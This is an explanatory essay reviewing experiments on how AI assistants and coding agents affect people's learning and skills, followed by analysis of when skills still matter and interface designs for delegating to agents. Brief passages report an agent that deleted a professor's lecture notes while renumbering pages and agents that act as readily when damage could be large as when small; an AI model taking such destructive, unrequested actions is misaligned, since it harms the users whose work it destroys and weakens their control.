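The best-known experiment on learning at work was run at Anthropic by Shen and Tamkin and reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that lets a Python program do several things at once. All of them used Python at least weekly, and more than half had been programming for at least seven years, but none had used Trio.

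Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed a message every second while other functions ran, and the second was to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. All participants had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the instructions were to finish the tasks as fast as they could.

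People with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic's summary. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 out of 27 points and call it 17%, although it is closer to 15%. The gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738). If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred (p = 0.01).

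The assistant didn't reliably save time either. People who had it finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The assistant did help people finish. Everyone who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code) and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. They suggest that people without the assistant got better at debugging because they had more errors to fix. The median number of errors was three in the group without the assistant and one in the group with it. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as forgetting to tell the program to wait for a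 function's result, and the quiz covered the same ideas.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately from access to the assistant. People who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, so typing alone doesn't seem to have taught them.

Weaker debugging skills would make it harder to oversee an agent's work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers with more Python skill fixed far more of the silent defects in an agent's code. Someone who learns a library by having AI write the code may be less able to check that code later.

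The size of the effect depends on the task. In a pilot with 20 people, the assistant saved a significant amount of time, and the gap in quiz scores was more than twice as large as in the main experiment (d = 1.7). Many people without the assistant got stuck on Python details unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about those details for the main experiment. Small pilots also tend to exaggerate effects.

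### Six ways to use the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted people with the assistant into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a question or two, then delegated all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
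| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the assistant write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without the assistant. These averages alone don't establish that asking for explanations prevents the harm, or that people who delegate can learn just as much by spending another four or five minutes asking questions.

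The table can't show that the patterns caused the scores, because people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood similar libraries would find it easier to ask a good question about concepts, and would probably have scored well anyway. Someone who was lost might keep asking the assistant to fix the code, which would explain why the iterative debuggers were both the slowest and the lowest scorers. The groups are also tiny. The 86% is the average of two people, and the six patterns cover only 24 of the 26 people with the assistant. Anthropic also says that this analysis doesn't establish causation.

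The random assignment supports a narrower conclusion, that access to this assistant lowered the average score of people told to work fast. The assistant used GPT-4o, a 2024 chat model. People had to decide what to ask and then move the code into their own file, whereas an agent would have edited the file and run the program itself. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with an agent, which is reasonable, but they didn't test one.

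### What happens with a coding agent?

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses, all with help from AI. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The rest used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

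The agent's users built more accurate games and finished sooner. They then scored much lower, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, on 12 questions about their own code. Some of the questions asked which functions the code contained, which is naturally harder to answer for people who didn't write it. The agent's users did not do clearly worse on questions about what would happen if part of the code changed, which are arguably better tests of the understanding a programmer needs.

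Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add features to their game, using only the restricted chatbot. The agent's users did slightly better, but the difference was not reliable. Balepur and colleagues argue that two effects cancelled out, because the agent's users started with better code but understood it less. Their statistical analysis fits this account.

The agent also hid differences in skill. Among students who used the chatbot, those who knew more about web development built better games. Students who used the agent built about equally good games regardless of how much they knew, though the more knowledgeable ones still understood their code better. A manager who judges newcomers by their finished work could therefore miss that some of them understand little of it.

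Balepur and colleagues point out that understanding one program is different from having a skill. A student might forget how this game works and still be able to write another. To find out whether the agent impaired skill formation, the researchers would have had to give students a new project to do without it.

Bergh and Vassar's experiment has a similar limit. They gave 55 computer science students three short C programming tasks, with either ChatGPT or a web search to help. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks and the others scored 69%. But the ChatGPT group remembered less when questioned afterwards, scoring 41% to the others' 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%.

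Neither group forgot much over the two days, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less at the start rather than forgotten faster. But the questions covered details of the three tasks as well as general programming ideas, so they partly measured memory of the session rather than what students could do in the next one.

### Practice in school mathematics

Practice problems in school mathematics have little value beyond what they teach. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in *PNAS* in 2025, tested AI help with such problems at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

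Some students practised with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. Others used a tutoring version that gave hints written by teachers and held back the answers. A third group had no AI. All three groups later took a test without AI.

Students with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI but scored 17% lower on the test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems but scored about the same on the test as students without AI. Holding back the answers largely removed the harm to test scores.

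The loss with ordinary GPT-4 was 0.19 standard deviations, about a quarter of the gap that Shen and Tamkin found. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues suggest that students used GPT-4 as a "crutch" while they practised. Students who ask for the answer to a problem finish it without practising the method.

Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned. Adults may be better at noticing when they learn less. Shen and Tamkin's participants who had the assistant reported learning less than those without it, and some wrote afterwards that they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention. Balepur's students also recognised that they understood their code less well with the agent, but still preferred it.

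### Giving up sooner

AI might also make people less willing to keep trying without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three online experiments with 1,222 adults in total. Two used fractions and one used reading comprehension. One group could use a chat assistant that already had the answers, so they could type "answer?" and receive the solution. After five to 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems without help.

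The table shows the results for those last three problems. The control group never had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

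The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying the assistant's answers. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only six of 191 from the AI group, so more people who were weak at fractions stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

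Skipping could account for up to about half of the gap in problems solved in each experiment. People's pay did not depend on their answers, and skipping had no penalty. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a skip as a sign of low persistence. Skipping might also be sensible for people who have just had answers on demand and see no reason to solve three more fraction problems for the same pay. People might try harder at work, where giving up has consequences.

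In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. As with the six patterns, people chose how to use the assistant. The 37 people who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, compared with 77% for the control group, although neither group had help from AI. That difference probably comes from who chose to ignore the assistant, and the gap between people who asked for hints and those who asked for answers could have a similar cause.

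These adults had presumably learned fractions years before, so the experiments show what happens to practice and effort over about 15 minutes rather than how people acquire a new skill. If AI does make people give up sooner, they would learn less from the work they still do by hand.

### When learners did as well or better with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the US up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. About half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. All the students then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, also without AI.

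On the first test, students without access to AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and students with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later, the group without access scored 49.5%, and the group with access was still 5.1 points ahead. Each difference was about 0.27 standard deviations. The second essays by students with access were also clearer and more relevant to the question.

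Some of the first gain may have come from cheating, because students with access to AI broke the test rules more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for at most about a third of the gain. It can't easily explain why these students were still ahead a week later.

AI did some of the writing for these students, and they spent more of their time reading and searching. They were tested on the topic, so those who handed over part of the drafting could use the time to learn what the test covered. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who delegated the coding handed over what they were meant to learn, as did the school students who got answers to their practice problems from GPT-4. This difference could explain much of the conflict between the results, though no experiment has compared the two situations directly.

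Time pressure may also have mattered. Shen and Tamkin told people to work as fast as possible, whereas the Middlebury students had to stay for at least 50 minutes, and those with AI spent as long learning as those without it. Contractor and Reyes warn that students who use AI to save time in ordinary coursework might learn less overall, even if they learn more per minute.

The researchers also used the chat logs to separate students who had AI explain things from students who had it do the work. Again, the students had chosen how to use AI. Both groups scored above the control group on the first test. A week later, the estimated gain was 0.29 standard deviations for students who asked for explanations and 0.19 for those who had AI do the work, but neither figure was statistically significant on its own. Students who had AI do the work had also written better essays with it, but that advantage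 disappeared when they had to write without it.

Contractor and Reyes combined their own results with 13 other randomised trials in which students used AI and later took a test without it. On average, AI raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations. The estimates from the other trials ranged from a loss of 0.19, for ordinary GPT-4 in the Turkish school, to a gain of 0.86, for engineering students with a structured guide to using AI. The average mixes very different uses of AI, and many of the trials tested tutoring systems or teacher-led lessons. The analysis excluded working professionals, so it leaves out Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

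Two of the programming trials are closer to delegation. In a trial by Bassner and others, students in Munich who had unrestricted ChatGPT did better on a programming exercise than students without AI, but learned about as much. Kazemitabaar and others gave beginners aged 10 to 17 a model that wrote Python code. These beginners did far better than other learners while they had the model, and about as well on a test immediately afterwards. The two trials suggest that access to working code doesn't always harm learning, but both were small and could have missed a modest loss.

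AI can also produce teaching material without doing the learner's task. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a mathematics experiment with 274 people, learners who received help written by ChatGPT gained 17%, while those without help gained about 2%. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) tested AI-written walkthroughs of what a program does as it runs. The walkthroughs improved beginners' immediate scores at one university but not at another.

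### What the short delays leave unknown

Shen and Tamkin's participants took their quiz within minutes of finishing the tasks. A gap that opens in half an hour may also close quickly. A programmer who learns little about Trio today may learn it next month when he needs it again. Or he may give that task to an agent too, and still know little about Trio after 50 tasks. The quiz can't show which is more likely, because that depends on how he does the later tasks.

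Even a short delay before testing can change the result. Contractor and Reyes found no clear difference in essay quality while one group was writing with AI, but a week later the students in that group wrote somewhat better. In Kazemitabaar's study, young programmers who had used AI also did about as well as the others at first, and perhaps better a week later. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, by contrast, the gap stayed almost the same for two days. An immediate test therefore does not reliably predict what people will remember, whether or not it shows a loss.

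Some evidence covers longer periods. Contractor and Reyes report that classes in Sierra Leone that used an AI tutor in half their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks gained 0.26 standard deviations on a test without AI. They also describe a 2026 study by Strömberg and others, in which AI raised students' homework scores but lowered their exam results. The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests AI had done it for them. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui that found lasting losses after undergraduates used AI for coursework.

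These longer studies fit the idea that learners lose most when AI does their practice for them, but they took place in schools and universities. None of the trials described here followed newcomers to a job for months while they worked with agents. Newcomers may have more reason to learn than paid participants, because colleagues will expect them to fix things. They may also have less time to learn, and managers who want problems fixed quickly.

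It is also unclear whether people who learn with AI become worse at supervising it. Shen and Tamkin came closest to testing this with their debugging questions, but they asked people to find errors in short examples. Someone supervising an agent has to notice errors in a much larger piece of work, often without knowing that there are any.

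## Is the skill still needed if the software does the work well?

Losing a skill does harm only if somebody still needs it. People have given up many skills to software without regret, and delegation lets them do things they never could themselves. But a person may need a skill to take over when the software fails, to check its work, or to specify what it should do. Better software and automated checks can remove much of the need to take over or check. The need to specify the work lasts longer, because only the user knows what she wants.

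### Skills that few people miss

Few accountants regret no longer adding up columns by hand, because calculators and spreadsheets do it. Similarly, programmers once wrote in assembly language, which spells out a processor's individual instructions, until compilers could produce those instructions from more readable languages such as C. Haldar argues in *LLMs are compilers* that good compilers made skill in assembly irrelevant, and that language models are compilers too, translating English into a programming language. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* adds that machine-level code is now much harder to follow than it was in the 1960s and 1970s, so programmers should be glad they don't have to read it.

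Some people also feel they no longer need to be able to write code. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One said their engineering skills were declining, but "I just don't need them anymore!"

The employees estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. One engineer, who normally worked on parts of software that users never see, built an interface that astonished the company's designers. Rytilahti, Puhtila and colleagues describe "citizen developers", who can produce applications with a language model but have no technical background, and so had no skill to lose.

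The 27% is the best figure available for this benefit, but it comes from people estimating the value of their own employer's product. It also includes things they could have built but wouldn't have bothered with, such as small tools and interactive charts, so it is a better measure of extra work than of new abilities.

### Three reasons to keep a skill

| Reason | What the administrator has to be able to do | When the reason lapses |
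|---|---|---|
| Taking over | Restore accounts herself if the agent stops | The work can wait, or a backup does it better than she would |
| Checking | Notice that the agent has deleted the wrong account | An automated checker catches the errors she would catch, and more |
| Specifying | Say which accounts count as inactive | The request has only one sensible meaning, or a wrong guess is easy to see and reverse |

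People who use a calculator rarely need to take over its work or check it. If it breaks, they use another one, and they seldom redo its arithmetic on paper. But they still have to know whether to multiply or divide.

Whether to stay ready to take over depends on how much harm a delay would do. Suppose the administrator would need 16 hours of practice a year to stay good at restoring accounts, and the agent is unavailable in an emergency once every five years. If practice saves her 20 hours in that emergency, she has practiced for 80 hours to save 20. But if 400 colleagues can't work during those 20 hours, practice saves up to 8,000 working hours. A second agent may still be a better backup than a person who last restored an account three years ago, as long as it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Two agents that depend on the same model could easily be unavailable together.

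Software has already replaced human checking for some tasks. The automated check in Claude Code, for example, blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. But an automated check needs a standard, such as an approved list to compare with the deleted accounts. It can't detect an error in that list unless somebody has supplied a way to recognise one.

A person's knowledge can also matter after an automated check has found a problem. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an article from the software security company Trail of Bits, describes a developer whose copy of Vendetect, a tool for finding plagiarised code, kept crashing. Claude attributed the crash to a complicated function and rewrote it. The crash disappeared, but so did the tool's output, and its automated tests failed. The engineer who had written Vendetect reviewed the change, restored the original function and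 found the real cause within minutes. Two of the developer's files had names that differed only in capitalisation, and Macs treat such names as identical by default. The tests were enough to reject the bad repair, but finding the right one took someone who knew the function was sound. This is one anecdote about a model that is now a year old, and a better agent might have found the cause itself.

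The administrator can specify the job without knowing how to write a database query, but she needs to know that some accounts belong to people on leave and that others run services. This is knowledge of her organisation rather than of the software, so she could keep it even if she lost the ability to operate the software.

But people often work out what they want by doing the work. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* points out that programmers who write code themselves develop a specification in their heads as they write. An agent could replace some of this process by asking good questions. For example, an administrator who would never have thought of accounts that only receive mail can still answer a question about them.

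### Is an agent like a compiler?

Most programmers could safely forget assembly once they had compilers, but forgetting how to read code would be riskier when an agent writes it. A compiler also makes decisions for the programmer, such as where to keep each value in memory, but it has to follow the programming language's published rules about what a program means. An agent receives a request that may have many meanings. As Keles observes in a blog post about language models and compilers, "give me a note-taking app" describes a huge number of possible programs, and the model has to choose one.

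Trail of Bits instead emphasises that compilers are deterministic, whereas a language model may produce different code each time it gets the same prompt. Vando, in *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, replies that a deterministic model would cause all the same problems, because prompts don't have defined meanings as programming languages do. This seems right, since an agent that always took "inactive" to mean 180 days without a login would delete the backup account every time. Consistency would still help a little, because the administrator could learn how the agent interprets her words, at least until an update changed that interpretation.

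Even a request to translate existing code can be ambiguous. Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate into Python a C function that adds one to a number. All three gave the obvious translation. But Python can add one to an integer of any size, whereas C limits the size of the number and doesn't define what happens when the addition exceeds that limit. Trail of Bits considers this a change of meaning that the models missed.

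That is a little harsh, because the Python version gives the same answer wherever C defines one. The translation is wrong only if the original programmer relied on a particular compiler's behavior beyond the limit, where it might, for example, start again from the lowest number. But the models had only the code, and a human translator couldn't have told from the code alone whether the programmer did either.

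Compilers haven't made the skill of writing assembly useless to everyone. Most programmers could forget it partly because a few specialists kept it. For example, cryptographic code should take the same time whatever data it handles, because an attacker can learn secrets from differences in timing. Most programming languages have no way to specify this. Until recently, some programmers had to write those parts in assembly, according to Trail of Bits, which has since built a compiler extension for the purpose.

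### How far tests and proofs close the gap

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, proposes to narrow the gap by turning what the user wants into statements that a computer can check. For example, a user who asks to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A single test with the expected answer settles which one the user means.

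A test covers only the inputs somebody chose, so passing it doesn't establish that a program is correct. *Decided or Open?* (2026) stresses this limit for automated code repairs. A runtime check examines each result as the program produces it, so it catches an error only when the error occurs, while a proof covers every possible input.

Proofs remove that limit, but they only show that the program meets its specification. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that a proof can give the user the assurance she wants only if the specification captures what she wants the program to do. The administrator could have a proof that a program deletes every account with no login for 180 days and leaves all others unchanged, but the proof would not show whether 180 days was the right limit or whether to spare the backup account.

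Specifications can also be wrong in ways that are hard to see. Lahiri describes one for a program that finds the items two lists have in common. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it as strong, but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. Imperial College London gives an example of a more thorough kind of test, which tries thousands of random inputs. The example checks only that each number in a sorted list is no larger than the next, so on its own it would also accept an empty list.

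An automated method found the gap that the experts had missed. It takes a correct answer, alters it and checks whether the specification rejects the altered version. So software can help check specifications as well as programs. But the method starts from examples of correct answers, which depend on what the user wants.

A formal specification written by a model can fail to expose the mistakes it is meant to catch. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models 1,403 short programs, 903 of them wrong, with a description of what each should do. The models wrote a formal specification for each program, and a separate tool checked the program against it. Some wrong programs passed, either because the specification was too weak to expose the mistake or because the model had copied the mistake into it. More elaborate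 prompting did not fully solve the problem.

It may work better if the software proposes examples and the user judges them. TiCoder writes several versions of a program, finds inputs for which they give different answers, and has the user pick the right one. In a study of 15 professional developers that Lahiri cites, using TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests that people can specify much of what they want without writing code or logic, as long as they can recognise the right answer.

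### The skill of a person and the skill of a job

Sociologists had a similar argument about earlier technology. Harry Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), argued that employers divide skilled work into simple tasks and move the thinking to managers and engineers. He rejected the reply that average skill was rising, because an average can hide a loss of skill among workers behind a gain among managers and engineers. Braverman also showed how official categories could create an apparent rise. US statistics classed truck drivers as semi-skilled because they operated a machine, but classed men who drove teams of horses as unskilled.

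*The Deskilling Controversy* (Attewell, 1987) criticised this account's theory, evidence and methods, especially as applied to computerised office work. An earlier review, *Computing and Organizations* (Attewell and Rule, 1984), distinguished changes within an occupation from shifts between occupations. For example, a clerk's job can become simpler while the company employs fewer clerks and more analysts. Attewell's study of insurance found that computers had raised the skill of existing jobs more often than they had lowered it.

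Later evidence is mixed. *What's Happening to 'Skill'?* (Grugulis, Warhurst and Keep, 2004) reports that British research in the 1980s found that skill levels had risen in most occupations but changed little in jobs that already needed almost no skill. Employees' discretion over their tasks later declined, even as most jobs became more skilled. By contrast, Naked Capitalism's *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* (2019) describes data from more than 150 countries suggesting that factory workers' tasks had come to require less skill since the 1950s.

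Grugulis and colleagues also distinguish the skill a person has from the skill a job requires. Braverman was mainly concerned with the job, whereas research on pilots and programmers who rely on automation is about the person. If the administrator's job no longer requires her to restore accounts, she can forget how without harming the work. The danger, as Bainbridge described, is that the job still requires the skill once every few years but gives her no practice in between. The job can also come to require less skill while she keeps all of hers, which may be bad for her pay even if the accounts are in perfect order.

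### What heavy users report

For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to records of how they used Claude. The people who delegated most were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and four other aspects of work. Overall, 57% said AI had made their skills more valuable, and this share rose with delegation. Heavy and light delegators were about equally likely to say they learned more with AI (68% overall).

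Anthropic's engineers sounded less sure in 2025. Some feared a "paradox of supervision", in which they need coding skills to supervise Claude but lose them by using it. One worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to do the work alone. A senior engineer said that learning to program the hard way had taught them what a good answer looked like, and that they would worry more if they were just starting out. Others thought they had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, or that they could recover lost skills if they needed to.

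The survey and interview findings can both be true, because the survey was about the value of people's skills, and a skill can gain value while its owner gets worse at it. An administrator who manages five times as many accounts with an agent may be worth more to her employer, even if she has forgotten how to restore one. Anthropic itself says the survey doesn't rule out skill erosion.

People also have trouble noticing that they have lost a skill. The accountants who forgot how to do fixed-asset accounting found out only when their firm stopped using the software. Anthropic's study of its engineers cites research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped up their work. People who misjudge a task they have just finished may well misjudge a skill they haven't used for months. The engineers' fears are therefore no more reliable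 as measurements than the survey respondents' optimism.

Both groups were also unusual. Anthropic could not rule out that the most enthusiastic people were the readiest to delegate, although the results changed little when it accounted for how long people had used Claude. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. The engineers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and its questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, began by asking for their names.

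Some of the engineers occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay sharp. If they recorded how long each problem took and how many mistakes they made, they would learn more about their skills than they can from either set of answers.

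## How can work be divided so that people keep control and skill?

People can divide the work by habit, as when an engineer sometimes works without Claude to stay sharp. Designers can also build a division into the software by deciding when it acts, when it asks the user, and which parts the user does. Several of these designs prevent particular errors, but they take time or effort and often don't improve the overall result. Researchers have rarely measured how they affect skill.

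### When should software act without asking?

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out a rule for when software should act on a guess about what its user wants. His example was LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. If the probability was high enough, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

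The probability needed depends on how good or bad four outcomes are. Suppose an agent suspects that the administrator wants a dormant account disabled. Each outcome in the table has an invented value, where 1 is best.

| | She wants it disabled | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The agent disables it | 1 | 0 |
| The agent does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Doing nothing when she wants the account disabled is still worth 0.4, because she can do it herself. If p is the probability that she wants it disabled, then on average acting is worth

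p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and doing nothing is worth

p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.6p.

The two are equal when p = 1/1.6 = 0.625, so the agent should act only if it is more than 62.5% sure. In general, the threshold is

H / (H + B)

where H is the harm an unwanted action does compared with doing nothing, and B is the benefit of a wanted one. Here H is 1 and B is 0.6. If the agent deletes accounts instead of disabling them, an unwanted action might be worth −4. H is then 5, and the threshold rises to 5/5.6, or about 89%.

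The agent can also ask the user. Suppose asking about a deletion is worth 0.9 if she wants it, because answering takes her a moment, and 0.8 if she doesn't, because the agent has interrupted her for nothing. The agent should then do nothing if the probability that she wants the deletion is below 29%, ask if it is between 29% and 98%, and delete without asking only if it is above 98%.

Those figures assume that the administrator answers correctly. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers blocked a dangerous command. If she stopped unwanted deletions at that rate, asking about an unwanted deletion would be worth about −3.5 instead of 0.8, and asking would not be the best option at any level of confidence. She would have to stop more than about a fifth of them for the prompt ever to be worth showing. The figures depend on the values chosen, but a prompt is always worth less if people approve it without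 reading.

The rule also needs a good estimate of p. LookOut's designers trained it on about 1,000 emails to answer one narrow question, but an agent with an open-ended job has to weigh many possible readings of a request. Current agents don't seem to follow such a rule. It would make them act less often when a mistake could do more damage, but the agents that Ji and colleagues tested acted about as often whether the potential damage was large or small.

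Horvitz also recommended "doing less" when the software is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it showed the user the likely week. Similarly, an agent that is uncertain about an account could disable it and put off deleting it. His paper explains how LookOut worked but doesn't compare people who used it with people who didn't.

### Letting the user choose how much to hand over

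Under Horvitz's rule, the software decides when to step in. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, proposed interfaces that let the user decide how much to delegate each time. They took the idea from sports teams, whose captains call "plays". A play names a goal and a range of acceptable ways to reach it. The user and the software share a breakdown of each play into smaller tasks, so the user can call the whole play, add restrictions or command the steps one by one.

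*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) gives the example of an operator who wants an unmanned aircraft to photograph a target. The operator can call a play for the whole task and let the software choose the aircraft and the route, or direct the flight from one waypoint to the next. Miller also separates the size of the task from the authority delegated with it. He lists seven degrees of authority, from "full", where the software needn't even report back, to "none", and different parts of the same play can have different degrees.

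The administrator could have a play for retiring accounts that gives the agent full authority to collect login dates, lets it disable accounts unless she objects, and requires her approval before it deletes any. She could also require her approval for the definition of "inactive", which she can't decide through an ordinary deletion prompt.

Flexibility in delegation takes time. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller (2014) says that calling a play is very fast, adding details takes longer, and negotiating or reviewing a plan takes longer still, though it gives the user a better idea of what will happen. Every instruction also relies on unstated assumptions. A football captain who calls for a long pass doesn't have to tell the players not to shoot their opponents. Miller thought that machines lacked this shared background. Current models have much more of it, but the agent that deleted a professor's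 lecture notes while renumbering pages evidently still lacked some.

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments on plays. People supervised up to eight simulated robots that tried to capture an opponent's flag. In the first experiment, plays raised the success rate and shortened missions when people couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people did best when they could switch between plays and manual control, although they found this slightly more work. The third compared eight versions of the interface, and the flexible versions were better with four robots but not with eight.

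A likely reason is that choosing how much to delegate takes attention, and a person directing eight robots has little left for it. Someone running several agents at once would have the same problem. However, the robots had a fixed list of plays, and an agent that accepts any sentence as an instruction may be easier to direct or harder to predict. The closest current equivalent to these plays is probably the reusable instructions called skills in Codex.

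### Reviewing the plan

Many agents can show the user a plan before acting. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, so they don't approve plans automatically, but this rate doesn't measure whether reviewing plans improves the work.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that did six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some people could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action as the agent reached it, some could do both, and some could do neither. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

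| Task | Neither | Approve each action | Edit the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set and change alarms (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip (good plan, poor choice later) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one exchange out. People could fix this only by editing the plan, and few did. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and people's edits made the results worse. In the trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and some people caught this when they had to approve that action.

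Neither kind of involvement reliably improved the average result. Involvement also didn't help people judge whether to trust a plan. In all four groups, they were right about half the time, mainly because they trusted the flawed plans as well as the good ones. He and colleagues suspect that the plans' clear structure made them look correct. Involvement also made the work more demanding and left people less confident.

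The agent still got the task wrong in about a third of the 717 cases with a high-quality plan, often by filling in a detail incorrectly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues more generally that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level detail.

The agent used GPT-3.5, which is very old, and the rule of one action per step caused problems for both the model and its users. A current agent could probably carry out two exchanges from one step, and might ask the user about a clumsy edit instead of following it. The misplaced trust is more likely to persist, because better models write more convincing plans.

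A better layout might help people review plans better. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, first interviewed ten people who build software. Six described skimming or rushing through plans, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One had skipped a section that would have saved them 30 minutes later. Another had a plan that could not have worked because it overlooked a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki.

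The researchers then built a tool, also called Waypoint, that divides a plan into parts and shows the agent's assumptions. Users can challenge an assumption, edit a part, or add a test that the finished software has to pass. In an experiment, 16 developers used both Waypoint and the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, a larger share of their corrections concerned what the software should do and how to verify it, and a smaller share concerned how the plan was presented. They reported more control with Waypoint but spent longer on the review.

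It is worth spending extra time on a job that would take the agent hours to redo, but not on a small change. How much control people say they have is also weaker evidence than the errors they catch, since He's participants felt less confident when they were more involved, even where their involvement helped. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis by Liu and others of 16,991 runs by programming agents, which found that the agents frequently departed from their plans. In those runs, suitable plans helped, but poor plans did worse than no plan.

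Planning with an agent may help people keep using their skills. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues wrote part of the code themselves to show the agent what they wanted, and questioned its design choices, such as using two classes. One warned that "if you provide a high level plan, you get high level code". Developers who question the design are practising design, though the interviews can't show how much skill this preserves.

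### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another way to make people think is to delay the machine's answer. Researchers call such designs *cognitive forcing functions*. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer.

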